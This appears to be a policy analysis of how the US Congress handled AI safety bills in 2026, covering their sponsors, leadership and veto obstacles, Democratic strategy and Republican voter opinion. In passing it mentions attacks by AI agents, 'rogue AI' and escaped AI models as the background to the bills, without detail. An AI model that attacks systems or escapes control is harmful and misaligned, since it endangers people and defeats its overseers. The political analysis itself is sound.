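By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Each of the main safety proposals had a Republican and a Democratic backer.

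| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Where it stood in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing leaders for a vote |
| Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; suspend state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced, without enough support to advance |
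| Representatives Moran (R) and Lieu (D) | Require a "kill switch"; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Lieu seeking support |
| Senators Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Build on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | Text not yet published |

Johnson told reporters that Congress could not have "a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would lose its edge over China. None of these four bills contains a moratorium, so his argument applies to them only to the extent that testing or paperwork would slow companies down.

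Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025. When they asked for a vote a year later, they cited the recent attacks by AI agents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley avoided a confrontation with Trump. He told Roll Call that he welcomed the informal testing the administration was already doing and wanted to "put a little more process around it".

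The bill faced an obstacle unrelated to whether senators believed in AI risk. Hawley was asking for floor time from John Thune, the majority leader, who largely controls what the Senate votes on. Thune was working on his own proposal, the Thune-Klobuchar bill, and thought it the "right approach". Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, was working on it too.

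Hawley went further at a hearing on rogue AI at the end of the month. He called for companies to be liable for harm their models cause, and Democrats praised him for it, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Trump and the companies signed their voluntary Accord the same week. Thune still said that some "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary, while Johnson preferred a voluntary framework.

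No AI safety law appears to have passed in the month after the 3 November elections. Democrats are due to control both chambers in January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so Johnson and Thune will no longer set the schedule.

### Why Congress did not act

A president's opposition can stop a bill that most legislators support. Suppose 300 of the 435 House members would vote for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If the Speaker agrees with the president and never schedules a vote, their support has no effect. Members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign, but a Republican who signs publicly defies the party's leaders.

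Republicans in Congress have broken with Trump before on a subject he called a hoax. In November 2025, four House Republicans joined the Democrats in a petition to force a vote on releasing the government's Epstein files. Trump dropped his opposition shortly before the vote, and the House passed the bill by 427 to 1. Many Republicans had evidently been willing to vote for release but not to be among the first to ask for it. Some may privately support AI testing in the same way, but the Epstein bill was short and simple, cost no industry anything, and had the support of an intensely interested public.

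What lawmakers did in September fits this explanation better than a change of mind. Thune, Cruz and Hawley were all still working on their bills the day after the posts, and no sponsor of the four proposals is known to have withdrawn. But any deterrent effect would be hard to detect, because a Republican who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill would leave no record.

Presidential opposition also cannot explain why the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had gone a year without a vote before Trump called AI risk a hoax, although he had resisted AI regulation for much longer than that. Several other obstacles were in the way:

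- **Time.** The House was about to leave for six weeks, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to a tight timetable and other priorities. But the leaders set the timetable, and the House did find time that week to pass a bill on data centres' electricity costs.
- **No agreed plan.** Neither party had united behind one bill. Several senators said that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch the day after the posts.
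- **Pre-emption.** Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Some safety advocates disliked the Obernolte-Trahan bill for the same reason.
- **The 60-vote rule.** Most Senate bills need 60 votes out of 100, so a determined minority can block them.

Any one of these could have been enough to prevent a law in September. Two days after the posts, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI than before but expected slow progress.

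Solender points out that crises sometimes lead the parties to agree, and cites laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed in 2021 and 2022. President Biden supported all three, so they show that Congress can act after a shock, but not that it can do so against a president's wishes.

The veto will matter more once Democrats control the schedule. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Democrats had 235 House seats and 51 Senate seats, and all of them voted for an audit law, they would need 9 Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 16 Republican senators and 55 House Republicans. A group the size of the one that spoke to MS NOW might be enough to pass a law in the Senate, but it would be far too small to override a veto.

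The president can also influence a law without vetoing it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but will have to write something light enough for Trump to sign. Londono works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that result, but the reasoning holds whether or not one favors light regulation. Legislators who have not changed their minds about AI may still drop liability from a bill and keep a requirement to publish safety plans to get Trump's signature.

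Jacobson and colleagues found this kind of agreement in the states but doubt it will last. Democrats may accept a mild rule because they see it as a first step, while Republicans may accept it because they hope no more rules will follow. A light federal law could therefore pass in 2027 with votes from both parties without bringing them closer on AI safety regulation.

### Democrats and the president's stance

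Democrats responded to the posts by demanding action. Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia quoted Trump's phrase "SICK conspiracy" and replied that researchers say the risks are real. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson was never likely to agree, but the demand was still useful in an election campaign.

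The posts gave Democrats someone to argue against, but there is little sign that the posts created the Democratic position. In August, House Democrats had already asked for hearings on escaped AI models. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who wanted Congress to act that same week, aimed his criticism at the technology companies' voluntary pledges.

By the end of the year, regulation was still not a purely Democratic cause. Walkinshaw attacked Trump and asked for "bipartisan AI safeguards" in the same post. Jeffries cited Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work, though it has a Republican co-author and some Democrats oppose it. Lieu privately proposed that a Democratic House create an AI committee with members from both parties. Smith also writes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, so most voters probably did not hear Democratic candidates emphasize it.

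This could change in January, when a Democratic House can hold votes that force Republicans to choose between an audit law and the president. Democratic leaders have an incentive to hold these votes even if the bills cannot survive a veto. The votes would put Republicans on record and might win some of them over, but they would also put Democrats in the news as the main advocates of regulation. Merkley and Stecula blame the same pattern for Republican doubts about climate change.

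### What Republican voters hear

Republican voters heard their leaders disagree about whether AI is dangerous but agree more about what to do. Trump called the danger a hoax. Tillis said it was not, but he wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself before Congress put some of the results into law. Johnson preferred voluntary measures, and Thune wanted light regulation. Hawley was unusual in asking for mandatory testing and liability.

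A Republican who follows these politicians could therefore stay worried about AI but conclude that companies should take the lead. That would weaken support for AI safety regulation even if no one believed in a conspiracy. Support had not weakened much by early October, when 61% of Republican voters told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted stricter regulation. On regulation, Republican voters seem closer to Hawley than to their party's leaders in Congress.

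The dissent may also have reached few of Trump's supporters. Republicans who criticised the hoax claim on MS NOW were speaking mostly to people who already disagreed with Trump, while the president addressed his own supporters directly. In Zaller's terms, a Republican voter might readily accept what Tillis said but was unlikely to receive it. Steve Bannon, who spoke at an event on AI in Washington the day after the posts, has a smaller audience than Trump, but it consists largely of Trump's supporters.
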